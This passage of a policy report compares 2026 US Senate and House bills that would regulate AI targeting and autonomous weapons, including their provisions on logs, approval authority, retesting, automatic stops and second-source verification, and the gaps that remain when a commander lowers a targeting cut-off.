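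The most important proposal is part of the annual defence bill for 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would write the existing review of autonomous weapons into law, require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic, and set up a repository of failures and near misses. Much of the testing would fall to the office whose staff the Pentagon has halved and whose budget it proposes to cut by two-thirds.

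Four bills from members of Congress contain more detail. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* expressly covers AI that recommends targets for lethal operations. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* covers autonomous weapons, and parts of it apply to any military AI. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* covers weapon systems that use AI to create, prioritise or recommend targets. Representative Don Beyer introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* with support from both parties.

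| Control | Closest provision |
|---|---|
| A log | Kelly and Schiff: records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, good enough for a later review |
| A named authority | Gillibrand: written approval before deployment by an official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Schiff: a designated commander reviews any material expansion of the target set |
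| New checks after a change | Kelly: retesting after a significant software update or a change in operating conditions. Schiff: a new review if the algorithms or intended targets differ materially |
| Automatic stops | Schiff: the system ends an engagement that it cannot complete within the authorised targets, area and time |
| Independent corroboration | Beyer: for five years, verification with a source that AI alone did not generate |
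| Protection for staff who object | Kelly: a way for operators to report doubts about reliability without fear of reprisal |

Several of these provisions might not apply to a lowered cut-off. Kelly's retesting rule concerns weapons that select and engage targets without human supervision. Schiff's bill exempts semi-autonomous weapons, for which a person selects the target, from its advance review, including the repeat review after a change to the algorithms. The only provisions left for such systems are the commander's review of a wider target set and continuous monitoring for changes that call for new tests. A lower cut-off could count as widening the target set, but a commander could argue that the set is still "members of the armed group" and has not changed.

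The incident repository in Kelly's bill has a similar gap. It would collect cases in which software selected targets contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody struck them. These reports would be very useful for finding false positives. But if the commander ordered the lower cut-off, the software's selections match the commander's intent, and staff might see nothing to report.

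The second-source requirement in Beyer's bill comes closest to restoring a standard of evidence, though its wording could allow a second source that is not independent of the first. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) supports the bill's aim but argues that control "cannot be reduced to who clicks last". The bill would also require the Pentagon to tell Congress within a year how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force, which would inform the argument about speed.

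None of the bills by Kelly, Schiff and Beyer sets an expiry date for a looser standard, bans target quotas, or requires a force to measure the precision of the cases a lower cut-off adds. A legislator could add all three provisions without publishing anything about how the software works. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, summarised in MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*, would bar autonomous systems from carrying out lethal strikes without human authorisation, but it would do little about a system in which a person authorises every name after 20 seconds.

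The House version of the defence bill, passed on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own version on 14 July because Democrats objected to the military action in Iran and the level of spending. On 22 October the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged Congress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* to include strong safeguards in the final bill.
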